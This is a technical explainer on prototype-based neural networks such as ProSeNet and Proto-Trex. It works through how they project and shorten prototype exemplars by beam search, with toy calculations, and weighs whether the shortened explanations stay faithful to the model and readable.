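# Shortened prototypes in neural networks: how they are found, and whether they are faithful and readable

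## How prototype networks explain a decision, and why their examples are shortened

A prototype network is a neural network that classifies an input by comparing it with a small set of stored reference cases, called prototypes, which it learns from labelled training data. For example, it classifies a restaurant review as negative when the review is similar to prototypes that count towards the negative class. This is a form of case-based reasoning, in which a physician or mechanic judges a new case by recalling similar old ones. The approach interests researchers because the comparison can also serve as an explanation. The network uses these similarities to make its prediction, so a developer can display the most similar cases beside the prediction to show readers what the input resembled.

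Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built such a network for images of handwritten digits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, compared patches of images instead of whole images. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, applied the idea to sequences such as reviews, vehicle fault logs and proteins. Their network, ProSeNet, also shortens the cases it displays, and it is simple enough to follow by hand. It is small by present standards. The version for restaurant reviews has two layers of 100 units, and its reviews have at most about 25 words. Prototypes are still in use, and *MD-ProTector* (2026) uses them to detect text written by language models.

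### From a sentence to a prediction

ProSeNet consists of an encoder, a layer of prototypes and a table of weights. The encoder r is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. Ming and colleagues take the state after the last word as the embedding, e = r(x), a vector of m numbers that stands for the whole review x. The prototype layer holds k vectors p₁ to pₖ, also of m numbers each. For each of them the layer computes the squared distance to the embedding and converts it into a similarity score, the activation:

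dᵢ² = ‖e − pᵢ‖²

aᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²)

The activation equals 1 when the embedding and the prototype coincide. It drops to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and to 0.02 at a distance of 2, so distant prototypes hardly affect the result.

The table of weights W has one row per class and one column per prototype. To score class c, the network multiplies each prototype's activation aᵢ by its weight for that class, W(c, i), and adds the products: z(c) = Σᵢ W(c, i) · aᵢ. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(z(c)) by the sum of the exponentials over all classes.

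ProSeNet allows no negative weights, which makes its sums much easier to read than those of the older digit network by Li and colleagues, which passes raw squared distances to its final layer. In that network, a prototype that looks like an 8 has a weight of −20.45 for the class "8", so a large distance from it almost rules out that class, and the network predicts the class that has not been ruled out. In ProSeNet, similarity to a prototype can only raise a class's score. Ming and colleagues also penalise large weights, so that fewer prototypes affect each class, and they penalise prototypes that lie too close together. Without that second penalty, training often produced near-duplicates once the number of prototypes, k, exceeded two or three times the number of classes.

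### A printed explanation

Ming and colleagues give the example of the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", which ProSeNet classifies as negative. The explanation uses two prototypes, both weighted towards the negative class. "Good food but worst service" has an activation of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1, while "service is really slow" has an activation of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives 1.45 and 0.33, so the two prototypes add 1.78 to the negative score, about four fifths of it from the first. Their distances from the input, calculated from the activations, are 0.61 for the first and 1.10 for the second. If nothing else contributed to either class, the softmax would give the negative class a probability of about 0.86.

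The ranking is a little surprising, because "Service is really slow" repeats the complaint nearly word for word but gets less than half the activation of the other sentence. Perhaps the encoder responds to the shift from praise to criticism in "good … but", though we can't check this from the printed sum.

The example is also unusually easy to read because its two prototypes have five and four words. Before shortening, prototypes averaged 20.1 words in Ming and colleagues' review data and 274.5 amino acids in their protein data.

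### Turning a vector into something readable

The sentences in the pizza explanation stand in for prototypes, which the network stores as lists of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to lower the loss, and there may be no sentence whose embedding matches the result exactly. Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, add that one cannot simply decode such a vector into text, because text consists of discrete words while the embedding space is continuous. Their system, Proto-Trex, puts a prototype layer on top of pre-trained language models.

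One remedy is to train a decoder, a second network that maps embeddings back to inputs. Li and colleagues trained an encoder to compress images of digits to 40 numbers each and a decoder to rebuild them. When they fed the network's 15 prototypes through the decoder, they got sharp, recognisable digits. The network's test accuracy was 99.22%, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. But the legible pictures depended on a penalty that pulled every prototype towards some training example. When Li and colleagues dropped that penalty in an experiment on pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real observations. Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes for natural images. Ming and colleagues raise the concern that a decoder for sequences may also produce meaningless output, and that it takes a lot of computation to train.

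They chose projection instead. Every four rounds of training, ProSeNet replaces each prototype vector with the nearest embedding of a training example:

pᵢ ← the e in r(X) that minimises ‖e − pᵢ‖

Here r(X) stands for the embeddings of all training sequences. After this step, the prototype corresponds exactly to a training text. Chen and colleagues do the same for images, using only patches from the prototype's own class. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes each resulting prototype as identical to some training patch in the embedding space.

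Projection can reduce accuracy, however, because it changes the network. Chen and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, including that the prototypes move only slightly, the correct class's score can fall, and a wrong class's score can rise, by at most a fixed bound. The prediction therefore stays the same if the top two scores differ by at least twice that bound. With ten prototypes per class, the number Chen and colleagues used, their formula never puts the bound below about 6.9, so the guarantee applies only to images whose top two scores differ by about 14 or more.

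When Friedrich and colleagues added a prototype layer to SBERT, a model that embeds whole sentences, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.6% on restaurant reviews and from 84.4% to 73.2% on toxic comments. They attribute part of the loss in their sentence-level models to projection. They dropped projection for prototypes made of individual words, so the network keeps its learned vector, and the reader sees the nearest neighbour in the training data only as an approximation of it.

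A third option is to describe each prototype by statistics of the texts closest to it instead of by a single example, as *MD-ProTector* does for its 16 prototypes. For instance, 77.6% of the texts closest to one prototype for machine-written text contain a quotation. When the descriptions were recomputed on random halves of the data, they agreed fairly well, with an average cosine similarity (1 means identical direction) of 0.84 for machine prototypes and 0.91 for human ones. However, some prototypes have no distinctive feature listed, and a table of frequencies gives readers no specific example to compare with the input.

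### What a whole example hides

Projection yields a complete training example, including details that may be irrelevant to the decision. In one of Friedrich and colleagues' explanations, the input praises "the good food and kind service". The prototype that contributes most is a review that cheers for someone called Oliver, calls the place a hidden gem in Mandalay and mentions great friends and great times, but says nothing about food or service. The contribution is calculated correctly (0.52 × 8.07 = 4.20), but a reader cannot tell whether the network matched the repeated "great", the exclamation marks or the general enthusiasm. The name Oliver presumably played no part, but the explanation does not rule it out.

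The longer a text is, the harder it is to tell which part of it a match is based on. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) describes a ten-sentence review that moves from a long wait to good food to a rude waiter and concludes that the meal was not worth the money. If the network matches it to other reviews that also cover several things, the reader cannot tell which of them the match is based on. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) finds the same problem within a single sentence. A sentence may praise a film's stunning visuals and criticize its predictable plot, but a prototype for the whole sentence captures only the overall sentiment.

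Some methods therefore shorten the example. Ming and colleagues project onto a subsequence, which keeps some elements of a sequence in their original order and may have gaps between them. They find it with a search that deletes one element at a time, and their published examples print the remaining words in capitals. From a review that also mentions the decor, the prices and the salmon, the search keeps "excellent food", "nice" and "was amazing". Friedrich and colleagues instead keep a segment, which is an unbroken run of words. In one case they cut a review to its opening sentence, about the quality of the place and its service, which removed the mention of a helpful employee named Jayden and the promise to return.

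Shortening does not change the number of prototypes, which researchers treat as a separate problem. Someone inspecting a model with 100 prototypes of 20 words each would have to read 2,000 words. Ming and colleagues found that accuracy on reviews levelled off at around 40 prototypes, so a developer can often use fewer. Hong and colleagues started with 200, removed those that sentences rarely or never matched, retrained the model, and kept the same accuracy with about 20. Having fewer prototypes does not make the remaining ones easier to read. The term "pruning" can be confusing because Chen and colleagues and Hong and colleagues use it for removing whole prototypes, while Friedrich and colleagues use it for shortening the text of one prototype.

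### The vector, the example and its shortened form

An exemplar is the training example, whole or shortened, that a reader sees in place of a prototype vector. When the example is shortened, a single line of an explanation involves four objects.

| Object | Symbol | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector | p | The numbers that training produced |
| Whole exemplar | x | A training example whose embedding r(x) lies near p |
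| Shortened exemplar | s | What is left of x after the deletions |
| Embedding of the shortened exemplar | r(s) | The vector the encoder produces when it reads s alone |

The encoder processes the shortened text s separately, so r(s) generally differs from the full example's vector r(x). It can be closer to the prototype vector p than r(x) was, or much further away. ProSeNet then sets p to r(s), a step called write-back, so the network compares inputs with the displayed text, at least until further training changes p. With display-only shortening, the reader sees s but the network keeps using the old vector.

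Published descriptions do not always make clear which of the two a system does. Friedrich and colleagues do not say which they used for their shortened sentences, but their results suggest write-back. After the cuts, the same input's similarity to two shortened prototypes moved from 0.90 to 0.92 and from 0.79 to 0.76, while its similarity to a prototype they had not shortened stayed at 0.84.

A minimal exemplar is one that cannot be shortened further without breaking a stated condition of closeness to the original. Friedrich and colleagues, for instance, initially require a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the shortened and original versions, so an exemplar is minimal if any further cut would take the similarity below 0.8. The same exemplar might already be too short under a stricter threshold, so whether it is minimal depends on the condition.

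### Faithful and readable

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the prediction. This definition follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses nearly the same one, and adds that researchers can only measure faithfulness through proxies, whose results vary between tasks and models. Readability is how easily and correctly a person can understand the exemplar. Both differ from plausibility, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes as being convincing, whether or not the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *SCM-based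 Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) also warns that people in the courts may act on a coherent account that misrepresents how the model decided.

The distances to the prototypes enter a prototype network's prediction, so Li and colleagues are right in one respect to call their explanations "loyal to what the network actually computes". But Jacovi and Goldberg regard built-in interpretability as a claim that needs proof like any other. The formula shows how the network uses a distance, but not why the encoder put two texts close together. A reader who sees "service is really slow" beside a complaint about slow service will supply their own reason.

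Shortening can make a prototype more readable but less faithful, or the reverse. If only the displayed text is cut, a rambling review may become a clear sentence whose embedding is far from the vector the network uses. Write-back removes that mismatch but doesn't ensure that the shortened text makes sense. One of ProSeNet's strongest negative prototypes, with a weight of 4.64, comes from a review that complains of slow service, greasy noodles and bland sushi and ends "probably wo n't ever go back". The shortened version is "slow service greasy bland ever go back". Without "wo n't", the ending read on its own means the opposite of what the customer meant. Ming and colleagues print the deleted words in lower case around the remaining ones, which restores the meaning, but the reader then relies on words that the network no longer takes into account after write-back.

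## Beam search for a shorter prototype

To shorten a training sequence, ProSeNet tries deleting one element, runs the encoder on what remains, and measures how far the new embedding is from the prototype. It doesn't use a list of important words or rules of grammar. The elements are words and punctuation marks in a review, amino acids in a protein, and events in a vehicle's fault log. One event can include several faults that occurred together, so deleting it removes all of them.

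### Projecting onto part of an example

Ordinary projection moves a prototype to the nearest embedding of a whole training sequence. Ming and colleagues widen the choice to sub(X), the set of all subsequences of all training sequences. Their Equation 3 selects

s = the sequence in sub(X) that minimises ‖r(s) − pᵢ‖

and then sets pᵢ to r(s). They want s to contain the critical events without the noise around them, though the equation itself refers only to distance.

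sub(X) is usually too large to search exhaustively. A sequence of T elements has 2^T subsequences, because each element can be kept or dropped. A 25-word review therefore has 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, subsequences. The training set for the restaurant experiment has about 63,600 reviews, so if they were all that long, an exhaustive search would run the encoder about two trillion times for each prototype. The protein sequences have up to 512 amino acids, and 2⁵¹² is a 155-digit number. Ming and colleagues give the time complexity of the exhaustive search as O(2^T · N), where N is the number of training sequences and T is the length of the longest.

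The paper instead uses beam search, which deletes one element at a time and, after each deletion, keeps only the w candidates nearest to the prototype. Its experiments use a beam width of w = 3.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

The appendix of the paper lists the procedure in twelve numbered lines. Lines 9 and 11 only mark the ends of blocks. The others do the following for one prototype pᵢ:

| Line | Step |
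|---|---|
| 1 | Find the w training sequences whose embeddings lie nearest to pᵢ, and call this set S |
| 2 | Create an empty record, s_opt, for the best sequence seen so far |
| 3 | Repeat lines 4 to 10 until S is empty |
| 4 | Create an empty set Ŝ for the next candidates |
| 5 | Go through the sequences s in S, one after another |
| 6 | Compare s with s_opt, and store the nearer of the two in s_opt |
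| 7 | Check that s has at least one element |
| 8 | Add to Ŝ every sequence that results from deleting one element of s |
| 10 | Make the w members of Ŝ nearest to pᵢ the new S, or all of them if there are fewer than w |
| 12 | Set pᵢ to r(s_opt) |

The printed listing closes only two of its three nested blocks, so it is unclear whether line 10 belongs inside the loop that begins at line 5. The procedure makes sense only if line 10 runs after that loop, when Ŝ contains the shortened versions of all w candidates.

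Each round replaces every candidate in S with versions one element shorter, even if all the shorter versions are worse. Without the record in line 6, s_opt, the search would lose a good sequence as soon as it shortened it.

The record also ensures that the final s_opt is no further from the prototype than the nearest whole training sequence, because the whole sequences from line 1 pass through line 6 before the search deletes anything. Writing s_opt back therefore moves the prototype no further than ordinary projection would, and often less. This helps accuracy, since the bound that Chen and colleagues proved for image prototypes depends on projection moving them only slightly.

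The first line limits the search more than the later ones do. It selects three training sequences, and the result can come from any of them. The fourth-ranked sequence is excluded, even if deleting one word would make its embedding match the prototype exactly.

Line 7 seems to contain an error. Its test accepts a one-word candidate, and deleting that word leaves an empty sequence, which the search scores like any other. A recurrent encoder given an empty sequence stays in its initial state, so a prototype close to that state could end up with an empty exemplar. Requiring at least two elements would prevent this.

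### A worked example with six words

An invented example with a much simpler encoder illustrates the search. This encoder gives each word a vector of two numbers and adds the vectors. The first number roughly represents praise, and a negative second number roughly represents complaint.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| the | (0.1, 0) |
| pizza | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| is | (0, 0.1) |
| good | (0.9, 0) |
| but | (0, −0.3) |
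| slow | (0, −0.8) |

The prototype is (1, −1). Suppose that the training set contains only the sentence "the pizza is good but slow". Its word vectors add up to (0.9, −0.9), which differs from the prototype by 0.1 in each number, so the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141. Line 6 stores the sentence in s_opt, and line 8 produces six shorter versions:

| Deleted word | Embedding | Distance to (1, −1) |
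|---|---|---|
| pizza | (1.0, −1.0) | 0 |
| is | (0.9, −1.0) | 0.100 |
| the | (0.8, −0.9) | 0.224 |
| but | (0.9, −0.6) | 0.412 |
| slow | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.906 |
| good | (0, −0.9) | 1.005 |

With w = 3, the search keeps the three versions that leave out "pizza", "is" or "the". In the next round, it stores "the is good but slow" in s_opt, because its distance is 0, lower than the full sentence's 0.141. It then deletes a second word from each candidate, which produces 15 four-word sequences. Only 12 of them are different, because deleting "pizza" and then "is", for example, leaves the same words as deleting them in the opposite order.

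The search continues until no words are left. The nearest candidate at each length is:

| Words left | Nearest candidate | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | the pizza is good but slow | 0.141 |
| 5 | the is good but slow | 0 |
| 4 | is good but slow; the good but slow | 0.100 |
| 3 | good but slow | 0.141 |
| 2 | good slow | 0.224 |
| 1 | good | 1.005 |
| 0 | (nothing) | 1.414 |

No later candidate can have a smaller distance than 0, so the search returns "the is good but slow" and sets the prototype to its embedding. This leaves the prototype unchanged because the two were already equal.

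The result is exact but awkward to read. The search removed the only word that identifies what is good, and kept "the" because its 0.1 happened to be needed for the sum. "Good but slow" would be much better to show a reader. It is half as long as the original sentence and lies at the same distance from the prototype, 0.141. The search reached it in the third round but discarded it because a five-word candidate was nearer.

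Ming and colleagues favour projection partly because it ensures that each prototype is an observed sequence. Shortening loses this guarantee, as the example shows. Nobody wrote "the is good but slow"; the search produced it by dropping words from a real sentence and keeping the rest in order.

In the toy encoder, deleting "pizza" changes the sum by the same amount whatever the other words are. ProSeNet's encoder is a recurrent network, so the effect of a word depends on the words before it and on how later words change the network's state. ProSeNet therefore has to run the encoder again for every shortened version.

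### What the search costs

In the worst case, the search shortens three candidates of 25 words, then three of 24 words, and so on down to three single words. A candidate with 25 words has 25 shortened versions, so the count is

3 × (25 + 24 + … + 1) = 3 × 325 = 975.

This compares with more than 33 million subsequences of a single sentence. The saving is small in the six-word example, where the search visits 41 of the 64 subsequences, counting the full sentence and the empty one. The saving grows with sentence length because the number of subsequences doubles with each extra word, while the number of candidates grows roughly with the square of the length.

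Ming and colleagues state the cost as O(w · T² · N). This is a correct upper limit, but it is much higher than their algorithm needs. The factor N would be appropriate if the search shortened every training sequence, whereas Algorithm 1 goes through all N sequences only once, in line 1, and then shortens at most w at a time. The number of sequences it scores is therefore at most

N + w · T(T + 1)/2.

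For the restaurant reviews, this comes to 63,600 + 975, or about 64,600 encoder runs per prototype, while w · T² · N is about 119 million. Because the encoder stays fixed during projection, a program can encode the training set once and reuse the embeddings for all prototypes. With 100 prototypes, the total is then at most 63,600 + 97,500, or about 161,000 encoder runs.

Long sequences still take a lot of computation. For a protein of 512 amino acids, the same formula allows up to 393,984 shortened candidates. Ming and colleagues' protein model has 200 prototypes, so one projection could require almost 79 million runs of the encoder, over a thousand times as many as it takes to encode the 62,000 training sequences. This is an upper limit, since most of their proteins must be shorter than 512 amino acids, given the average prototype length of 274.5. The amount of computation helps explain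 why they project only every few epochs (passes through the training data).

### What happens to the prototype between projections

ProSeNet projects its prototypes every four epochs. Between projections, training adjusts both the encoder and the prototype vectors, so a prototype that equalled r(s) right after line 12 soon differs from it.

One of the training penalties may even encourage the drift, because it pulls each prototype towards the nearest embedding of a complete training sequence. If the search has just placed a prototype at the embedding of a shortened review, the penalty immediately starts to pull it away, unless some complete review has the same embedding. Xu, Ren and Ming (2020), in *System and Method for Interpretable Sequence and Time-Series Data Modeling*, the patent application for ProSeNet, add that a program can save time by looking for the nearest sequence within the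 current batch of training data. The prototype may then be pulled towards a different review at each step.

The timing of the last projection determines whether the finished network uses the text it displays. Ming and colleagues trained their vehicle-fault model for 24 epochs and their protein model for 40. Both numbers are multiples of four, so the last projection could have come at the very end of training, though they don't confirm this. A projection at the end would leave each prototype exactly at the embedding of its shortened exemplar.

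ProSeNet is stricter with prototypes that a user has edited. It lets a user add, rewrite or delete prototypes and then trains the network further. During this extra training, it skips projection and recomputes pᵢ = r(sᵢ) at every step, where r is the current encoder and sᵢ is the text the user approved. The prototype therefore always equals the embedding of its text, even as the encoder changes.

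*TensorFlow-ProSeNet*, an independent version of the network by rgmyr, implements projection but not the beam search. In the accompanying notes, rgmyr calls the paper ambiguous about whether prototypes are shortened during training or only to help people interpret the finished model, and leans towards the second reading.

The paper's wording favours the first reading. Ming and colleagues introduce Equation 3 as the new form of the projection step, which they carry out during training. Both the equation and line 12 of the algorithm assign a new value to pᵢ, which would be unnecessary if the search only changed the display. It is unclear whether they ran the search at every projection or only at some of them to save time.

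### The missing length term

Directly below Equation 3, Ming and colleagues define |·| as the "effective length" of a subsequence, but the printed equation doesn't use this notation and contains only the distance. They also don't explain how effective length differs from ordinary length.

The definition of the vertical bars may just be in the wrong place, since they also appear in line 7 of the algorithm, where |s| ≥ 1 tests whether a candidate has any elements left. Alternatively, the authors may have intended the score to include a length penalty. That would fit their introduction, where they list simplicity as a goal and say they prefer shorter prototypes, but nothing in the printed equation favors shorter ones.

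The difference would change which text the search returns. Under the printed equation, a deletion helps only if it moves the embedding closer to the prototype, even slightly. This is why "good but slow" ranks below "the is good but slow" in the six-word example. A large enough length penalty would reverse this ranking.

The patent documents don't resolve the question. Xu and colleagues' application prints the same equation, with no length term, and repeats the unused definition. *System and method for interpretable sequence and time-series data modeling* (2023), the patent granted on that application, leaves both unchanged. One of its claims covers projection onto a subsequence by beam search. The claim requires the selected candidate to be "substantially equal" to the prototype but sets no condition on length.

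This agreement is weak evidence, because the patent text largely reproduces the paper. Both versions of the patent text also misstate the complexity of the exhaustive search as O(2⁷N), with a 7 where the paper has T. An equation that appears in both the paper and the patent could be correct, or it could be an unnoticed mistake copied from the paper.

The program that produced the published prototypes, if it includes the search, would show whether the experiments also penalised length. Ming and colleagues list a code repository for research purposes, which rgmyr describes as a "template repo". Until someone checks the scoring function in the original program, it is safest to treat the distance-only search as the published method and leave the question of a length penalty open.

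### Two different stopping rules

The appendix gives two conflicting accounts of when the search stops. In the pseudocode, the loop continues until S is empty, which means it deletes words until none are left. In the paragraph above the pseudocode, Ming and colleagues write that the search also stops when no further deletion produces a better sequence than the existing candidates. The patent documents repeat that paragraph.

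In the pizza example, the search would return the same five words under either stopping rule. Deleting "pizza" produces a candidate at distance 0, and no further deletion improves on it. The rule in the paragraph would end the search there, while the pseudocode would continue down to the empty sequence.

They give different results if the prototype moves to (0.9, −0.78) and the sentence and word vectors stay the same. The full sentence, at (0.9, −0.9), is then 0.12 from the prototype. Deleting any one word increases the distance. The smallest resulting distances are 0.156 for "the", 0.18 for "but" and 0.22 for "is". Under the rule in the paragraph, the search stops immediately and returns all six words.

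Under the pseudocode, the search keeps those three candidates and continues. Deleting both "is" and "but" gives "the pizza good slow", at a distance of 0.08. Deleting "but" alone raises the second number too far, from −0.9 to −0.6, and deleting "is" as well brings it back to −0.7. The two deletions therefore help together, although neither helps alone. Two rounds later, the search reaches "good slow", at (0.9, −0.8), which is 0.02 from the prototype. It returns these two words, whereas the other rule keeps all six.

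Stopping early would save limited computation, because the search starts with the longest candidates, which have the most shortened versions. A search that goes from 20 words to 15 and then finds no improvement has already scored half the candidates of a complete search. For a protein cut from 275 amino acids to 131, the share is 78%.

Anyone reimplementing ProSeNet therefore has to choose between the pseudocode and the early-stopping version. If both use the same score and starting sequences, the pseudocode is better for quality, because it examines every sequence the early-stopping version does and may find a nearer one. The published average lengths could have come from either version.

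### How much shorter the prototypes became

Ming and colleagues measured the effect of shortening on restaurant reviews and on proteins from UniProtKB, a public database of protein sequences:

| Data | Average length without shortening | Average length with shortening | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 20.1 words | 15.1 words | 25% |
| Proteins | 274.5 amino acids | 130.7 amino acids | 52% |

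They report no significant difference in accuracy on either dataset, but they don't print the accuracies with and without shortening or name a statistical test. The closest available figures come from their main experiments, which they repeated on ten random splits of the data. ProSeNet classified 95.5% of reviews correctly as positive or negative, compared with 95.6% for a similar recurrent network without prototypes. On proteins, ProSeNet's accuracy was 97.0% and the other network's was 97.4%. The results varied by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points between splits, so a loss of that size from shortening would be hard to detect.

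Shortening is unlikely to reduce accuracy much. Under the distance-only score, each shortened exemplar is at least as close to the learned prototype as the nearest whole example is, so writing it back disturbs the network no more than ordinary projection does. For the same reason, stable accuracy is poor evidence that the deleted elements were irrelevant. It shows that the network still works with the new prototype vectors, which would also be true if the search had removed meaningful words and kept meaningless ones.

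The size of the reductions needs similar caution. In each round, the search examines every shortened version of three candidates, and there are 20 versions for a 20-word review but 275 for a protein of 275 amino acids. With so many attempts, one will often land slightly nearer to the prototype by luck. The larger number of attempts for proteins may partly explain why they lost half their length and reviews only a quarter. If so, an amino acid can be removed because its removal happened to shift the embedding in a useful direction, even if it is biologically meaningful.

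Shortening also removes only five words on average, so most of a review remains. The typical shortened prototype is 15.1 words long, still three or four times the length of each of the two prototypes in ProSeNet's explanation of the pizza review.

Some of the printed prototypes are much shorter than the average. The complaint about greasy noodles and bland sushi keeps only seven words, and its ending shrank to "ever go back". This can happen because the software that splits the reviews into words turns "won't" into "wo" and "n't", and the search can delete each separately. The score treats negations like any other word, so the search ranks a version without "n't" higher if its embedding lies nearer to the prototype.

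Ming and colleagues also used the search on vehicle fault logs, again with w = 3. These sequences average only 2.31 events, so removing one event often discards half of the vehicle's history. The reported reductions in length don't include this dataset.

They didn't shorten the prototypes for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They give no reason, but deletion seems a poor fit for such data. The ECGs in their experiment have 125 measurements per second, so deleting one moves the rest of the heartbeat 8 milliseconds earlier. Duration often identifies an abnormal beat. One of their prototypes has a long flat line where a beat was dropped, and another has a long pause after a premature contraction. Deleting measurements from the flat stretches would shorten the curve, but a cardiologist would read it as a different rhythm.

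## How closeness is traded against length

Deleting words from an exemplar makes it quicker to read but usually moves its embedding away from the prototype. Any method needs a rule for how much closeness to give up for a shorter text. ProSeNet's printed equation scores only distance, so it allows no loss of closeness in exchange for a shorter text. Two other rules account for length: one adds a penalty for each word, and the other accepts any text that is close enough.

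### Three objectives

Let d(s) = ‖r(s) − p‖ be the distance between the embedding of a candidate text s and the prototype p, and let |s| be the number of words in s. The distance-only objective is

minimise d(s).

The rule printed in the ProSeNet paper rewards only a closer match. The only parameter to set is the beam width, which limits the search.

The penalised objective is

minimise d(s) + λ · |s|.

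Here λ is the penalty for each word, so deleting a word improves the score if the distance grows by less than λ. The developer sets λ, usually once for all prototypes. Ming and colleagues define an "effective length" but never use it. If they meant to include it in their score, the score probably had this form.

The threshold objective is

minimise |s| subject to d(s) ≤ ε.

One approach treats all texts within a distance ε of the prototype as close enough and favors the shortest of them. Either the developer or the reader can set ε. In Proto-Trex, Friedrich and colleagues let the reader adjust the threshold, which is a minimum cosine similarity rather than a maximum distance.

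Few readers could judge whether a distance of 0.2 is small. In ProSeNet, though, d(s) ≤ ε is equivalent to an activation of at least exp(−ε²). A reader could therefore ask for the shortest text whose activation against its own prototype is at least 0.95, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.226.

### The six-word sentence under each objective

The table uses the toy sentence "the pizza is good but slow" to show how the objectives differ. For each length, it lists the nearest text, that text's distance from the prototype, and its activation. The last two columns give the parameter values for which the penalised and threshold objectives select that length.

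| Words | Nearest text | Distance | Activation | Selected by penalty when λ is | Selected by threshold when ε is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | the pizza is good but slow | 0.141 | 0.980 | never | never |
| 5 | the is good but slow | 0 | 1 | below 0.071 | below 0.100 |
| 4 | is good but slow; the good but slow | 0.100 | 0.990 | never | 0.100 to 0.141 |
| 3 | good but slow | 0.141 | 0.980 | 0.071 to 0.082 | 0.141 to 0.224 |
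| 2 | good slow | 0.224 | 0.951 | 0.082 to 0.595 | 0.224 to 1.005 |
| 1 | good | 1.005 | 0.364 | never | 1.005 to 1.414 |
| 0 | (nothing) | 1.414 | 0.135 | above 0.595 | 1.414 or more |

The distance-only objective returns the five-word text. The penalty returns the most readable version, "good but slow", only if λ is between about 0.071 and 0.082. Slightly above that range, the penalty also removes "but", because removing it adds only 0.082 to the distance, and the text loses the contrast between praise and complaint. A developer who had not seen this table would probably not choose a λ in such a narrow range.

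The penalty never selects four words. Going from five words to four adds 0.100 to the distance, but going from four to three adds only 0.041, so any λ that justifies the first deletion also justifies the second. The threshold objective can select every length from five words down to none, depending on ε, because it requires only that the text be close enough.

The formula needs an added rule for breaking ties, though. When ε is 0.21, both "good but slow" and "the good slow" qualify, at distances of 0.141 and 0.200, and both have three words. The table uses the sensible rule of choosing the nearer one.

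The penalty also gives weaker control over the result than a threshold, which limits the loss of closeness however many words are cut. Under the penalty, the winning text s must score at least as well as the full example x, so its distance can be at most d(x) + λ(|x| − |s|). With λ = 0.08, a review cut from 25 words to 5 could end up 1.6 further from the prototype than the full review was. Even if the full review matched the prototype exactly, the activation could fall from 1 to 0.08.

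Both parameters depend on the scale of the embeddings. If an encoder produced vectors twice as long for the same sentences, λ and ε would have to double to give the same results. Cosine similarity avoids this because it depends only on the angle between two vectors.

### Proto-Trex and its prototypes

Proto-Trex has ten prototypes in the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues. Its sentence-level version encodes text with either SBERT or the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The prototype layer computes the cosine similarity between the input's embedding and each prototype, and a final layer weights the similarities and applies a softmax to produce class probabilities, as in ProSeNet.

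Friedrich and colleagues also tried ordinary distance instead of cosine similarity. With SBERT on restaurant reviews, accuracy was 93.13% with distance and 93.59% with cosine similarity. Training also converged faster with cosine similarity.

The paper's training loss adds several terms to the classification error. These pull examples towards prototypes of their own class and away from those of other classes, keep each prototype near some training example, spread the prototypes apart, and penalise large weights in the final layer. The paper also describes a step to remove negative weights, but gives the formula as min(w, 0), which would remove the positive ones. The weights in its examples are positive, so the intended formula was presumably max(w, 0).

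After projecting the sentence-level prototypes, the program retrains the final layer to fit the new vectors. The appendix compares results with and without projection. On restaurant reviews, the SBERT version scores 94.13% without projection and 93.59% with it. On toxic comments, projection reduces accuracy from 83.11% to 73.19%. Adding the prototype layer had lowered accuracy on those comments by only 1.3 percentage points, so projection accounts for most of the total loss.

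Pruning starts from the projected example, so its closeness condition limits only the additional movement caused by shortening. It doesn't cover the distance between the learned vector and the full example, and in the toxicity model that distance was evidently large enough to matter.

### How Proto-Trex shortens a sentence

Proto-Trex lets users change prototypes that they find unsatisfactory. A user can remove a prototype, replace it with a sentence of their own, or have the network learn a new one. Pruning is for users who simply want a shorter text. The user asks for a shorter prototype, and the cut must satisfy

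cos(r(s), r(x)) ≥ τ,

where x is the original example, s is the shortened one, and τ is 0.8 unless the user changes it.

Friedrich and colleagues call pruning a "weak-knowledge" interaction because the user doesn't have to know what the better text should be. They call it a "strong-knowledge" interaction, meant for users who are certain about their feedback, if the user also chooses the threshold τ. That seems fair, since choosing τ well requires some idea of how the encoder's similarities behave.

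The condition resembles the threshold objective, but the procedure in the paper's appendix cuts off everything in the example beyond two sentences or 15 tokens, provided the result still meets the similarity threshold. It doesn't search for the shortest text that meets the threshold.

The appendix to Friedrich and colleagues' paper lists all ten prototypes of the restaurant model after pruning. Eight are shorter than before, and the other two still have all three of their sentences. Pruning would have removed "Will definitely come back!" from one and "Substandard work." from the other, but Friedrich and colleagues kept both whole because a cut would change the sentiment too much. However, the illustration at the start of the paper shows the second one without "Substandard work."

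Most of the other texts stop after 15 or 16 words, often in the middle of a sentence. One ends "The sushi is so fresh and the flavors are", without the final "WOW". A complaint about a late table ends "didn't get our entree for", which drops the hour-and-a-half wait and the judgment that the service was terrible. Another stops at "I will", just before "not ever come back". Three of the shortened texts run into a third sentence, so the program can't always have enforced the two-sentence limit.

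The paper also prints two versions of one prototype. The review about high quality and amazing service ends after its first sentence in the main text, but continues with "Jayden was" in the appendix. The two versions have different embeddings, and it is unclear which one produced the similarity of 0.76 in the published explanation.

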